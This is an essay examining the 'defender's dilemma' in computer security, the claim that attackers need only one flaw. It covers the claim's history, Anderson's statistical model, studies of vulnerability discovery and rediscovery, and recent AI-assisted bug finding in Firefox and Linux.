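# The defender's dilemma in computer security and its critics

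## The claim and where it came from

The defender's dilemma is the claim that someone attacking a computer system must succeed only once, while those protecting it must succeed every time. Engineers, soldiers and officials have made this claim in various wordings since the early 1970s, usually to explain why organizations with competent staff and large budgets still suffer break-ins. The phrase is familiar enough that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made it the title of a 2015 report on the economics of security. Critics agree that attackers have some advantages but deny that these amount to a law, and they point to defenders' advantages that the usual wording omits.

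### The basic terms

A dental clinic might let patients book appointments through a website whose program sets aside memory for a 64-character name but never checks the name's length. A longer name would then spill into the neighboring memory. This mistake is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is an error in a system that someone could use to break its security. Anyone who works out which overlong name will make the server run commands of their choosing has an exploit, a working method or program that uses the vulnerability. The attacker is whoever wants to do this without permission. The defender is both the company that wrote the program and the clinic that runs it. The flaw is a zero-day while the company has had no time to prepare a fix. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and it protects the clinic only once the clinic installs it.

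Suppose the program contains forty such mistakes and the company patches thirty-nine. The defender's dilemma is that an attacker who finds the fortieth can still get into the server.

Not every attack relies on a zero-day. In the usual sequence, according to Cryptosmith's *Life Cycle of a Security Bug*, someone finds a flaw, the developer publishes a patch, and careful users install it. Someone then builds an exploit, which criminals use against the machines that haven't been patched. *Windows of Vulnerability*, an article that draws on the records of the CERT Coordination Center, an American clearinghouse for security incidents, acknowledges that deciding what counts as a flaw is subjective, since people may disagree about whether something is a feature or a vulnerability.

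The National Research Council's *Cybersecurity Today and Tomorrow*, which American scientific advisers wrote after the attacks of September 11, 2001, adds two more distinctions. A threat is an adversary with both the motive and the ability to use a vulnerability, and risk is the likelihood that harm follows. The dilemma is stated in terms of vulnerabilities, but people who run systems mostly care about risk, and much of the later argument depends on this difference.

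### Origins

The best-known wording of the claim comes from outside computing. On October 12, 1984, the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), which sought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying for the Conservative Party conference. The blast killed five people and narrowly missed her. Later that day, the IRA claimed responsibility and told the government that "we only have to be lucky once" and "You will have to be lucky always" (quoted in McIntyre, 2024, *The Iron Lady and the IRA*).

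The bomber had planted the device about a month before. In a comment on the National Archives' *The Brighton bomb* (2014), one police sergeant recalled serving in the outer security cordon the week before the conference, unaware that the bomb was already in place.

Engineers in the US Air Force had much the same idea twelve years earlier. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and needed to know whether the machine would keep their data separate. An obvious test was to have a team of experts try to break in, repair whatever flaws they found, and try again, a cycle the field came to call "penetrate and patch". Schell, Downey and Popek (1973), in *Preliminary Notes on the Design of Secure Military Computer Systems*, thought this approach naive. A test team looks where its members' experience leads them, so its failure to find a way in does not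 show that a hostile intruder will also fail. Repairing the flaws the team does find hardly hinders an intruder, as long as one remains that the intruder can find and effectively exploit. The slogan later lost the conditions that the attacker can find the remaining flaw and exploit it effectively.

In *Computer Security*, an article for an Air Force journal, Schell (1979) described what such teams had achieved. They logged in as legitimate users with access to a small part of the system and tried to reach the rest. Every time, they found serious weaknesses within hours or days. On an IBM machine that held confidential procurement records, they asked for the password file by name and the computer printed it. They examined one command-and-control system at length and judged it "insecurable" because its flaws were too fundamental to repair in practice.

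The case closest to the dilemma is Multics, which had the best security design of any system the teams encountered. Multics checked a user's request before carrying it out, but the user could change the request in between. Honeywell, the manufacturer, corrected every flaw the team had reported, but the team broke into the new version through a flaw that the corrections had created.

Schell was arguing for his own remedy, a small "security kernel" that would check every access to data, and he drew only on evaluations he had taken part in. His teams also started with a valid account, which an outsider would first have to obtain. Even so, the results are good evidence that penetrate and patch did not work on the machines of that decade.

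By 2002 the argument had reached ordinary programmers. Michael Howard and David LeBlanc, who worked on security at Microsoft, included a section on "The Attacker's Advantage and the Defender's Dilemma" in the first chapter of *Writing Secure Code*, and divided the dilemma into four principles. The bookseller O'Reilly lists them in its table of contents for the second edition. In paraphrase:

1. The defender has to protect everything, and the attacker picks whichever spot is weakest.
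2. The defender can prepare only for attacks that someone already knows about, and the attacker can go looking for new ones.
3. The defender has to stay alert all the time, and the attacker decides when to strike.
4. The defender has to obey rules, and the attacker can ignore them.

Fred Cohen (2003), reviewing *Writing Secure Code*, disliked most of the book and singled out two of the principles. He asked which rules the fourth meant, and he called the second an excellent example of why engineers need a "design basis", by which he seems to mean an explicit model of what a system must guarantee. He did not explain the objection there, but the rest of the review makes it clear. In his view, the chapters on overlong inputs, database inputs and web inputs all describe the same mistake, which is failing to keep data separate from the instructions that control a program. A designer who enforces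 that separation everywhere stops every attack that depends on confusing the two, including attacks nobody has yet imagined. In the clinic's case, a programming language that prevents writing past the end of the space for a name eliminates all the overlong-name flaws, including those nobody has found.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives this point a mathematical form. A Stackelberg model is a game in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it and then responds. Suppose there are N possible attacks and each round of testing finds one of them at random. If each repair covers only the attack just found, then when k attacks are still open, a round finds a new one with probability k/N, so the expected wait is N/k rounds. Adding up the waits from k = N down to k = 1 gives N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). For 100 attacks, the expected total is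 about 519 rounds, most of which find attacks the defender has already fixed. If the same 100 attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair closes a whole family, the expected total is about 29 rounds.

The paper also allows for repairs that don't stop every attack in the family they address, and a repair can open a new hole, as happened in Multics. Cohen's objection therefore shows that the word "only" in the second principle is wrong, but not that designers can foresee every family of attack.

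### Five claims in one slogan

The short form of the dilemma combines at least five claims, each of which can be true when the others are false: that there are too many flaws to find them all, that an attacker needs only one, that the attacker chooses the time and place, that the attacker loses nothing by trying, and that only prevention counts.

Whether there are too many flaws to find depends mostly on how much software there is and how well it was written. In a well-known calculation for very large programs, Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, concluded that the defender has little hope of finding the attacker's flaw first. Schell and his Air Force colleagues, by contrast, expected that a small enough kernel could be tested exhaustively. Even an endless supply of flaws would not guarantee the attacker an advantage, because each might be worth very little.

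Whether one flaw is enough for an attacker depends on how the defender has arranged the system. In 1972 the claim was close to true because, as Schell and colleagues explained, large parts of an operating system ran with complete power over the machine, so a mistake almost anywhere could expose everything. The clinic can limit the damage by keeping only appointment times on the booking server and putting the medical records on another machine behind separate protections. An attacker who exploits the fortieth flaw then gets only a list of appointments. But an attacker can still take over a program with exactly one flaw if that flaw is in the wrong place.

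This difficulty also applied to the IRA's own boast. In 1979 another republican group killed Airey Neave, a close colleague of Thatcher, and some months later the IRA killed Lord Mountbatten, a cousin of the Queen. Republicans had already been "lucky" twice, and according to McIntyre this hardened Thatcher's stance.

The attacker's choice of time and place is the hardest of the five to dispute. The National Research Council describes a typical case in which virus writers moved to word-processor macros, which are small built-in programs, once antivirus software could stop conventional viruses. It also notes that finding a new route takes time, and that the system is safer in the meantime. Choosing the target also helps an attacker less when the weakest point is fairly strong.

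The word "once" rests on the assumption that the attacker can keep trying without penalty. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads with probability q to the attacker's arrest or some other end to the campaign. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then p / (p + (1 − p)q). If q is zero, the chance is 1, however small p is, and the defender does have to be lucky always. If p is 1 percent and q is 20 percent, the chance falls to about 5 percent. Bombers risk capture. Police caught the IRA members who had planted bombs in London in March 1973 as they tried to leave from Heathrow airport. For computer intruders, q is often much closer to zero. Schell opened his article with an imaginary Soviet intelligence officer who promises his colleagues specific American secrets at almost no risk to their agents. But the risk of an attempt varies with the target and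 the method, and the number of flaws does not determine it.

The belief that only prevention counts came naturally to the military because, as Schell and colleagues observed, secret information cannot be recovered once lost. For a bank that can reverse a fraudulent transfer, or a clinic that can restore its records from a copy, noticing an intruder quickly may be nearly as good as keeping the intruder out. Richard Bejtlich, a security analyst, turned this idea into a counter-slogan, "the intruder's dilemma," which holds that the defender needs to notice only one sign of the intruder to begin a response.

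Some people made a version of that argument in the 1970s, saying that a computer need not block every unauthorized access if it kept a record of them all. But Schell reported that Multics kept such a record and logged the tiger team's intrusions, and the team then edited the record to remove every trace of itself. Detection can therefore replace prevention only where the intruder cannot tamper with the record.

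### Both sides in official summaries

Official bodies have sometimes qualified the slogan. The National Research Council wrote that an attacker may choose any of a system's many weak points, and that almost any system can be broken with enough time and effort. But it added that imperfect security still has value, and warned that pursuing perfection gets in the way of practical improvements.

The *International AI Safety Report*, a research review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, now presents both sides. In its first interim update, of October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that attackers need only one critical flaw to be able to cause damage, whereas defenders must find and patch every one to guarantee security. They added that an attack commonly takes several actions, each an opportunity for detection. They considered it unclear how AI would shift the offense-defense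 balance, meaning the relative cost of attacking successfully and of preventing it.

The same update reports a competition in which one AI system found 77 percent of the flaws the organizers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and patched 61 percent. By the slogan's standard this is a defeat, because the system missed nearly a quarter of the planted flaws, but a defender who hopes to make attacks slower and more expensive would welcome the result.

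The next full edition, published in February 2026, drops the one-flaw sentence from its section on cyberattacks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) instead describe an attack chain, the sequence of steps an intruder must complete to reach the goal. They stress that the same AI abilities serve both sides, since a tool that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for a defender, who may patch it first. They also give one answer to Cohen's question about which rules bind the defender. Operators in critical sectors find it hard to adopt AI security tools because no standard method exists for assuring the tools' quality, while attackers can do without that assurance. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, and expect the answer to depend partly on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards.

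## Anderson's statistical argument that attack is easier

Schell and his Air Force colleagues had found from experience that repairing flaws one at a time did not keep intruders out. Almost thirty years later, Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) tried to explain why with a calculation. Anderson compared how much testing an attacker needs to find any security flaw in a large program with how much a defender needs to find that same flaw first, and concluded that attack is "simply easier than defense."

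### Paddy and Brian

Anderson's example is a product on the scale of Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy works for the IRA and wants to steal a list of informers in Belfast from a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs, control of the commercial evaluation laboratories and help from allied governments. Anderson counts these resources as 10 million hours of testing a year, 10,000 times what Paddy can do.

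With a million bugs that each surface once in a billion hours, a tester comes across one about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds roughly one a year. Any of the million will do for him, but Brian has to have found that particular one. If each hour of testing has a 1-in-M chance of exposing a given bug, the bug stays hidden through T hours with probability (1 − 1/M)^T, which for large M is almost exactly exp(−T/M). The chance that Brian already knows about it is therefore

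1 − exp(−T/M).

For T = 10 million and M = 1 billion, this comes to about 1 percent. Brian finds nearly 10,000 bugs in the year and still has a 99 percent chance of having missed Paddy's.

Anderson printed different figures in 2001. He gave Brian 100,000 bugs and a 10 percent chance, which would take 100 million hours of testing. In *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter in the 2008 edition of his textbook *Security Engineering*, he used the same inputs and printed the correct results, 10,000 bugs and 1 percent. He added that Brian would have to draft 50,000 computer science graduates to reach 100 million hours. The original figures still appear, for instance, on Cybersecurity Wiki's page on *Why Information Security is Hard*.

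The correction makes Brian's position worse, so Anderson's conclusion still holds. The table shows how slowly more testing improves that position, on the generous assumption that every bug Brian finds gets fixed at once.

| Brian's total testing | Years at 10 million hours a year | Chance he knows a given bug | Hours Paddy needs to find a new one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million hours | 1 | 1% | 1,010 |
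| 100 million hours | 10 | 9.5% | 1,105 |
| 693 million hours | 69 | 50% | 2,000 |
| 4.6 billion hours | 460 | 99% | 100,000 |

Brian's first year of work adds ten hours to Paddy's work. Brian would need 4.6 billion hours to find 99 percent of the bugs, or about 2.3 million people working full-time for a year, and 10,000 bugs would still remain.

Anderson also overstated Brian's long-run chances. He wrote that Brian would find Paddy's bug after ten years, by which time Paddy would have nine more. Even with 100 million hours of testing a year, Brian would have only a 63 percent chance of having found the first bug by then, and about a 1 percent chance of having found all ten.

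### What the example assumes

The example assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find, which matters much more than the misprint. Suppose Paddy still finds a bug every 1,000 hours, but 1 percent of the bugs account for 90 percent of all discoveries. After one year, Brian has a 53 percent chance of knowing the bug that Paddy finds, because both men mostly find bugs from the same easy 1 percent. But the other 990,000 bugs are harder to find than before, so Brian needs about 23 billion hours to raise his chance to 99 percent, five times as many as in the original example. Unequal difficulty therefore helps a defender who wants to slow attackers down, but it makes finding nearly all the bugs take longer.

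Both men also search at random and independently of each other. If they use the same tools and read the same research, they will tend to find the same bugs, which helps Brian. Paddy gains if he looks where Brian's testers don't. Brady, Anderson and Ball point out in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999) that running t tests on one K-th of a uniform program cleans up that part as well as running Kt tests on the whole. So if Paddy spends his 1,000 hours on a thousandth of the code, he searches that part as thoroughly as he would by spreading a million hours over all of it. This doesn't help him if Brian has tested every part equally, but it helps a lot if Brian's testers have skipped the dull parts, such as the device drivers.

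The example favors Brian by assuming that no new bugs appear and that a bug he knows about no longer helps Paddy. Real companies keep adding code, and new bugs come with it. Anderson doubted the second assumption, and joked that Microsoft would start ignoring Brian's reports. He also noted that an American intelligence agency with a new exploit could report it and protect 250 million Americans, or keep quiet and use it against 500 million Europeans and Japanese.

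The last two assumptions, that one bug gets Paddy the list and that nobody notices him, both favor him. If he needed three different bugs, he would need about three years of testing instead of one. Detection would hardly affect his search, since he can test his own copy of Windows at home, but it could stop the break-in.

Anderson listed three possible ways out of what he called the "statistical trap." First, perhaps only 1 percent of the bugs matter for security. Paddy would then need 100 volunteers, or a gray market to trade in, but would still do far less work than Brian. Second, one fix might remove many bugs. If half of them let an input overrun its memory, as the overlong name did at the clinic, a new compiler might remove that half. Third, the part of the system that security depends on might be small enough for testers to find all its bugs, though Anderson thought software companies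 were unlikely to build such systems soon because they would make applications harder to write. *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), the corresponding chapter in the third edition of his textbook, adds a more modern way out, which is to watch for what breaks and repair it quickly.

### The model behind the example

Anderson's example simplifies a reliability-growth model, which describes how software fails less often as people test and repair it. If a program has a single bug, the chance that the bug is still there falls exponentially with testing. But an engineer named Adams studied the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems and found that large systems improve much more slowly. Their failure rate after t hours of testing is roughly k/t, where the constant k depends on the initial quality of the code and how much of it the tests cover. To get a program that runs for 10,000 hours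 between failures, engineers have to test it for at least about 10,000 hours.

The slow improvement comes from the mixture of easy and hard bugs. After t hours, testers have removed most of the bugs that show themselves much more often than once in t hours, and those that show themselves much less often cause few failures. Let ε be the rate at which a bug shows itself, and suppose the number of bugs with rates near ε is proportional to 1/ε. There are then as many bugs that take between 1,000 and 10,000 hours to appear as bugs that take between 10,000 and 100,000. Each bug survives t hours with probability exp(−εt), so the failure rate of the whole system is

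∫ ε · (k/ε) · exp(−εt) dε = k/t.

Brady and colleagues derived this distribution under fairly general assumptions, using mathematics borrowed from thermodynamics, and found that it agreed well with Adams's measurements.

For Paddy and Brian, the model makes Anderson's conclusion depend on k. After Brian has tested for 10 million hours and everything he found has been fixed, Paddy's 1,000 hours a year should turn up k/10,000 new bugs. That is one a year if k is 10,000, but one a century if k is 100. Brian can estimate k from his own records, because doubling his total testing should reveal about 0.69k more bugs. An attacker with few resources therefore has the advantage only if the defender's testers are still finding thousands of bugs.

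Even that estimate may be too favorable to Brian. Brady and colleagues observe that when a program has come to look reliable to one team, another team often finds important bugs soon after taking over, because each team tests differently. Brian can use his records to work out how many bugs remain for people who search as his testers do, but Paddy may search differently.

### Open and closed code

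In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson used the reliability-growth model to show that, under ideal conditions, keeping source code secret makes no difference in the long run to how quickly attackers find bugs. Suppose secrecy makes every bug λ times harder to find. If this also applies to the defenders, t hours of their testing are equivalent to only t/λ hours with open code, so the remaining bugs would cause failures at a rate of λk/t for someone who could read the code. The attackers can't read it either, so their rate is divided by λ, which gives k/t, the same as for open code.

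The same cancellation should apply to anything that helps attackers and defenders equally, such as a better testing tool. The cancellation holds only if there are many independent bugs, people find them at random, and someone fixes each one as soon as it is found.

Anderson did not think real systems met these conditions, and he meant the theorem to direct attention to the ways they fall short. Fixes are often slow. Adams found that IBM typically repaired a mainframe bug the eighth time somebody reported it. Programs also differ in their initial quality. Windows and the open system GNU/Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year when Anderson was writing, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and so should have had far more testing. He inferred that better code, more effective testing or both made up for Linux's smaller number of users. Bugs may also be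 correlated. In his 2020 chapter, Anderson cited a study that found a significant correlation among security bugs in OpenBSD, another open operating system, and took this as a sign that openness had helped there.

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, drop a different assumption, Anderson's treatment of the amount of testing on each side as given. They let hackers choose which system to examine. Good hackers report the flaws they find, while bad ones exploit or sell them. Anyone can examine an open system for free, but examining a closed one has a cost. A hacker's chance of being first to find a flaw depends on how skilled they are compared with everyone else examining the same system.

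In Park and Park's simplest model, two hackers, one good and one bad, choose between an open system and a closed one, and a flaw is worth more to the bad hacker. Suppose a flaw is worth 10 to the bad hacker and 4 to the good one, and examining the closed system costs 3. The bad hacker will choose the closed system if it raises the chance of finding a flaw first by more than 30 percentage points, but the good hacker needs an increase of more than 75. Secrecy therefore discourages good hackers more than bad ones. Park and Park prove that when someone does find a flaw, the first to find it is more likely to be bad if the system is closed, provided that a flaw is worth at least twice the search cost to a bad hacker.

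They extend the result to many hackers and many systems. With enough hackers, a bad hacker is more likely to be the first to find the flaw in a closed system than in an open one, even after allowing for the chance that nobody finds it. When bad hackers made up a fifth of the total, fewer than 100 hackers were enough in 48 of the 54 settings they tried. The largest number needed was 4,303, in a setting where good and bad hackers had almost the same rewards, skills varied widely and the closed system was expensive to examine.

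Park and Park call this the first rigorous modeling of security by obscurity and do not cite Anderson's theorem. The two results are compatible, since unequal rewards are another way real systems can depart from his ideal conditions. But their proof for large numbers of hackers requires that at least some good hackers can examine open systems at no cost. If every hacker faces even a small cost, competition may eventually drive out all but the most motivated hackers from both kinds of system, and the difference between the systems could disappear. Park and Park argue that it would persist for realistic numbers of hackers.

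They also leave out what happens after someone finds a flaw. They note that AI tools now let more people find flaws, while developers still have to check the reports and produce reliable fixes, and that the backlog is growing. They think this could strengthen the case for openness, because good hackers have less reason to search if nobody fixes what they report. But the model counts a system as secure if a good hacker is likely to find its first flaw, which is a useful measure only when flaws are scarce. Anderson's example program has a million bugs, so even if a good hacker finds one first, there are 999,999 others that Paddy could find.

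## Whether the flaws in a system can run out

In Anderson's example, a year of testing leaves 99 percent of the flaws undiscovered, so Brian has almost certainly missed the one that Paddy finds. This would change if Brian could search much more thoroughly. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concluded that when both sides put more and more effort into looking for flaws, the extra effort helps attackers at first and defenders later.

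In their model, a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws the defender missed. On average, their number is

A × (N − D) / N.

The table shows the result for a system with ten flaws when both sides find the same number.

| Flaws each side finds | Average number that only the attacker knows |
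| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When each side has found one flaw, the two are probably different, so the attacker nearly always has one that works. As both sides keep searching, the attacker's chance of having a usable flaw rises until each has found half the flaws. It then falls, because the defender has already found most of what the attacker finds. If a system has ten flaws and the defender has found nine, the attacker has to find all ten to be sure of having one that works.

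Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall. An army can go around a wall that covers half the border, so finishing the wall much more than doubles its value. France did not extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, and Germany planned its 1940 invasion to take advantage of the gap.

The model favors the defender by assuming that the last flaw takes no more effort to find than the first. If both sides search at random, as in Anderson's example, each new flaw takes longer to find and neither side ever quite finishes. The balance still turns in the defender's favor once each side has found half the flaws. But if each side had found 99 percent of Anderson's million flaws, the attacker would still have about 9,900 that the defender didn't know about, so a defender well past the halfway point can still face the dilemma in its original form.

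Garfinkel and Dafoe also assumed that the two sides find flaws independently and that nobody adds new ones. When they allowed both sides to find the same flaws more often than chance would predict, the general pattern held and the defender did better. They suggested that automated tools might produce more of this overlap than human searchers do. They expected the balance to favor defense decisively if such tools ever let defenders find a large majority of flaws, faster than programmers introduced new ones.

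### Evidence from bug records

Researchers had been arguing since 2004 about whether finding flaws noticeably reduces the number left. The usual reason for hunting flaws is that each repair leaves one fewer for criminals to find. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, reasoned that if the supply were shrinking, people should find flaws in a given piece of software less often as it ages, but he could not rule out a constant rate. He also thought that attackers were unlikely to come across the flaws that defenders had fixed, in which case fixing them would hardly reduce the attackers' supply.

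Rescorla used reports from ICAT, a public database of vulnerabilities, to check whether flaws in four operating systems were found less often over time. The rate declined only for RedHat 6.2, and he thought other factors might explain the decline. He found no convincing trend for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. The data for these three systems are consistent with a constant rate, but that is much weaker than showing that the rate was constant. ICAT also did not reliably record when each flaw had entered the code, so an old flaw could look like a new one.

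Two years later, Ozment and Schechter tried to do better in *Milk or Wine*, a study of OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. The two researchers collected the 140 vulnerabilities identified from May 1998 to November 2005 and read earlier versions of the source code to find when each one first appeared. They were mainly interested in "foundational" flaws, which were already in the first version they studied.

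Foundational flaws numbered 87, or 62 percent of the total. This roughly matched the share of old code, since at least 61 percent of the lines in the last version had not changed since the first. People reported 58 foundational flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall. Ozment and Schechter fitted seven reliability-growth models to the data. The only one that fitted acceptably implied that people had found 67.6 percent of the foundational flaws, which would leave about 40. The expected gap between reports had grown from about 20 days to about 42.

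The flaws in a fixed body of code became scarcer, but slowly. Half of the reported foundational flaws took more than two and a half years to find, even though the developers had already audited the system extensively.

The study's main weakness is that bug reports don't record how hard anyone was looking. Reports would also have fallen if researchers had lost interest in OpenBSD. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, and smaller sets for two web servers, Apache and Tomcat. At Mozilla and Tomcat, fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them, so the number of fixes may reflect staffing more than the number of flaws left.

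Shi, Zou and colleagues nevertheless reached a similar conclusion to *Milk or Wine* using longer records. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, they extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They found that both became less vulnerable with age, although today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

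A shrinking stock of flaws helps the defender more if attackers and defenders tend to find the same ones. Security researchers call it a collision, or rediscovery, when two parties independently find the same vulnerability. Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure how often this happens and got quite different numbers.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits to see how many of the underlying flaws other people had since found and made public. They estimated that this happened to about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a given stockpile within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined records of more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers. They estimated that 15 to 20 percent of the flaws were found independently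 by at least two parties within a year.

The estimates differ largely because they cover different searchers. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted duplicates among people who report flaws to software makers. These people often use similar methods and compete for the same rewards, which makes them more likely to find the same flaws. RAND compared a secret collection of flaws with those known to the public. The collection's owners had good reason to prefer flaws that others would overlook, and if a second secret group had found the same flaw, RAND's method would have missed it. The duplicate counts also miss some rediscoveries, because few people will report a flaw that the developer has already fixed.

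The collisions that matter for the defender's dilemma are those between an attacker and a defender, and RAND's figure comes closer to measuring these. At a collision rate of 5.7 percent a year, an attacker can expect most of a stockpile to last from one year to the next. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered RAND's analysis the most sophisticated available in 2019, though not conclusive, and thought it supported Rescorla's view that collisions were rare.

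Testers can also use collisions to estimate how many flaws a system has, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose one tester finds 60 flaws in a program, another finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The second tester found a third of the flaws that the first one found. If the second tester's 40 flaws are also a third of all the flaws in the program, there are 120 in total. The testers have found 80 between them, so about 40 remain.

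This "capture-recapture" estimate is too low if the testers tend to find the same things. Suppose the program really has 300 flaws, 90 easy and 210 hard. The first tester finds 54 easy ones and 6 hard ones, and the second finds 33 easy ones and 7 hard ones. On average they will share 54 × 33 / 90 = 19.8 of the easy flaws and 6 × 7 / 210 = 0.2 of the hard ones, which again makes 20. The estimate is still 120, but 220 flaws actually remain. (If the testers deliberately search different parts of the program, they share too few flaws and the estimate comes out too high.)

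The overlap that spoils the estimate also helps the defender, as it helped Brian when some bugs were easier to find than others. If the first tester is the defender and the second is the attacker, the defender has found only a fifth of the 300 flaws but half of the 40 that the attacker found.

### Duplicate finds in the age of AI tools

Collisions have become much more common on at least some projects since AI tools became good at finding flaws. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a software developer, on the private mailing list that receives security reports about the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. About two years before his comments, the list received two or three reports a week. Over the next year this rose to about ten a week, but the additional reports were worthless and AI-generated. By early 2026 the list was getting five to ten a day, and most were correct. Tarreau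 added that different people now reported the same bug every day, which had never happened before.

Clemens Lang of Red Hat, a Linux company, saw several independent groups using language models report the same flaw while it was still secret. Bagnall (2026), replying to him in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, reported something similar for Samba, a file-sharing program. He thought people had reported "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs more than once. As far as he could tell, the invalid reports were each wrong in a different way.

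A third is well above the 15 to 20 percent that Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated, but the higher figure is an offhand guess about one project. Some of the increase is also to be expected because more than ten times as many reports are arriving, and people will then find the same flaws more often even if they search independently. Duplicates could mean that the flaws are running out, or that everyone is using similar tools and finding the same easy flaws. The example with 300 flaws shows that a simple count of duplicates can't distinguish these two explanations.

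Running the same tool repeatedly on the same code shows more directly how much the tools have in common. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran each of five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models five times on ten small web applications. They compared the results with those of Snyk Code, a conventional scanner that follows fixed rules and gives the same answer every time. Of the 158 Claude findings that Snyk Code also reported, 134 appeared in all five of a configuration's runs. Of the 161 that Snyk Code did not report, 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 appeared in only one.

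Snyk sells the scanner used as the standard here, so agreement with it doesn't prove that a finding is correct. Repeatability doesn't prove it either, since in all 25 runs on one application, the models reported a database flaw in a function that printed the query without touching a database. In all 25 runs on another, they reported a database flaw that Snyk Code had missed and that was probably real. They also consistently missed some flaws. On the largest application, one configuration gave the same results every time and missed every flaw of a common type that lets outsiders reach files they shouldn't. Snyk's October 2026 follow-up, *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, ran each AI configuration only once per application, so it does not show whether newer models are more consistent.

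*The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports results for a different system, which uses past security fixes to look for similar mistakes elsewhere. Ten identical scans produced 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. On average, a second scan added 32 findings to the first, and a third added 18 more. So if a defender and an attacker each ran the system once, the attacker would have about 32 findings that the defender lacked. If the defender had run it twice, the attacker would have only about 18.

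Defenders can improve their coverage considerably by scanning again. But each repeat scan adds fewer new findings because the scanning system is running out of flaws it can recognize. As *The History Is the Detector* points out, repeated scans won't find a kind of flaw that the system can't recognize.

### Mozilla's claim that the defects are finite

The strongest claim that flaws can run out comes from Mozilla. In early 2026 it let Anthropic search Firefox for vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.6. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model found 22 in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it had fixed in all of 2025.

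Mozilla then tried an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, this single evaluation led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* notes that the security advisory for that release has only 41 entries. This is probably partly because Mozilla at the time grouped memory errors it had found internally under one entry.

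Mozilla's earlier attempts to use AI to find flaws produced too many false alarms to be useful. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the later improvement to a better "harness", the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. The new harness let the model write and run a test for each suspected flaw and discard those it couldn't reproduce.

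Mozilla concluded from the results that defects are finite and that "we are entering a world where we can finally find them all." Before 2026, it had expected only to make exploitable flaws too expensive for most attackers, not to eliminate them all. An attacker needed only one flaw, and could pay a skilled person to spend months looking for it in the parts of the code that automated tests covered badly. A model that finds everything a skilled person can find removes that advantage, because the defender can then find the same flaws cheaply. Mozilla had seen no type of flaw that people could find and the model couldn't. The model had also found no flaw that the best human researchers couldn't have found, which Mozilla attributed to Firefox's modular design.

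Later events show that the first large search did not find every flaw. On November 5, 2026, OpenAI released a model for security work, which it described in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) relays OpenAI's report that the model found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities, all of which Mozilla rated as high severity, and showed that 30 known problems were more serious than people had thought. A few days earlier, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) wrote in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla was still using AI models to find and fix flaws and that many recent releases had contained more security fixes.

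The three searches used different models and harnesses, and Firefox changed between them, so their counts of 22, 271 and 81 can't be read simply as a rise followed by a decline. The 81 could be old flaws that Mythos Preview missed, or flaws that Mozilla's programmers had added since. The two possibilities have very different implications for whether the stock of flaws is running out, and dating each flaw, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD, could distinguish them.

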